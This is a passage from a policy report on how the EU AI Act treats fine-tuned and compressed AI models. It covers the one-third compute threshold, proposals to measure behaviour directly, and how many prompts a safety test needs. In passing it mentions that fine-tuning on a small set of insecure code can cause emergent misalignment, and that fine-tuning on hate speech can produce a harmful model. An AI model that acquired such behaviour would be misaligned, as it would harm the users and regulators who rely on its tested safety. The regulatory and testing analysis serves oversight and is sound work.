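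*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't clearly define an AI model, which leaves it uncertain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, says that companies need to anticipate which changes will trigger new duties, since a system can move into a higher risk category over time. The documentation rules also help least with the models that are easiest to adapt, because developers who release a model under a genuinely open licence, with public weights, don't have to supply documentation to the companies that build on it unless the model poses systemic risk.

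### Is compute the right test?

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a company can estimate its training compute before it starts, without running safety tests, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, as the Commission's guidelines explain, because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. And it leaves most duties with the original developer, who can often fix a problem once so that thousands of companies don't each have to.

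The main objection to the compute threshold is that compute is a poor guide to how a model will behave. Fine-tuning on a small set of insecure code can cause emergent misalignment with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. Hacker and Holweg also describe an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, nobody would have to assess the result, because the developer didn't do the fine-tuning and may not know about it. The threshold also doesn't cover changes that involve no training, such as giving the model new standing instructions or linking it to a document collection.

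One proposal is to keep the one-third rule and add a quick review of likely consequences. A modifier would become a provider if either the rule or the review indicated it. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass the review, while fine-tuning on data from a source known for bias would not. The weakness is that someone has to recognise the danger in advance. A review would catch hate speech, but it could easily miss a few thousand insecure programs in a large set of code.

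Measuring behaviour directly would avoid that. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses comparing the two models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers could be too sensitive, though. Even two 4-bit versions of the same model can differ on individual tasks by chance, which would not justify calling each of them a new model.

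Regulators could also act through the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring developers to block large modifications or to withdraw access from companies that breach their obligations. These measures suit models that customers fine-tune on the developer's servers. They would do little once the weights are public, because a developer can't withdraw a file that others have copied.

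The one-third rule seems a sensible way to decide who documents a model, but it is a poor way to decide who tests it, because almost every adapted or compressed model falls below the threshold, including those whose behaviour has changed most.

### What organisations gain

Cost is the main reason to accept these complications. Hacker and Holweg note that creating a new model is generally not economically viable, so organisations adapt existing ones. A small firm, a school or a university department can afford to train a small adapter on a 4-bit base model. Because the threshold is high, most of them will never have to write a provider's documentation.

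Compression also lets organisations keep private data on their own machines. A clinic could run a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B on a single workstation without sending patient records to a hosting provider. Running the model locally removes one step at which the served model can differ from the tested one. The clinic would still have to protect any adapter it trained on those records, because an adapter can memorise some of its training data.

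An adapter kept separate from the base model is quick to correct. An engineer can replace a file of a few megabytes instead of a whole model, or switch the adapter off and use the base model while looking for the fault. Running the same prompt with and without the adapter can also help show where a harmful answer came from. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the base model because it can show whether the developer or the company that adapted the model caused a problem. Merging the adapter and rounding the weights loses much of this convenience, because each correction then requires merging, rounding and testing again.

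### How many prompts a safety check needs

Hacker and Holweg propose that developers test the base model on standard benchmarks, and that whoever adapts it test the adapted model in its intended setting. They acknowledge that this requires statistical testing, which can be a burden for small companies, most of all when harmful answers are rare.

Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 1% of a type of risky prompt, and the insurance company wants to know whether its fine-tuned 4-bit version gives them to 2%. By the usual standards, the test should have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equally safe, and an 80% chance of noticing a real rise of this size. If each model answers its own independent sample of prompts, the number needed per model is

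$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0295}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.01 and 0.02. The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. Halving the difference the company wants to detect would roughly triple the number of prompts, since the difference is squared but the rates also become smaller.

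Several of the fine-tuning studies tested safety with HEx-PHI, which has 330 prompts. With that many prompts per model, the chance of detecting a rise in harmful responses from 1% to 2% is below one in five. The rate would have to rise from 1% to about 4.5% to be detected four times out of five. A result of "no significant change" on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is as safe as before.

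Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed. If the new version gives a harmful answer wherever the old one did, and to some other prompts as well, about 800 prompts are enough. Errors by an AI judge increase the number needed. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers, the measured rates are about 6% and 7%, and independent samples require more than 10,000 prompts per model. It would be cheaper to stay with 2,300 prompts and have people read the flagged answers, roughly 140 to 160 per model.
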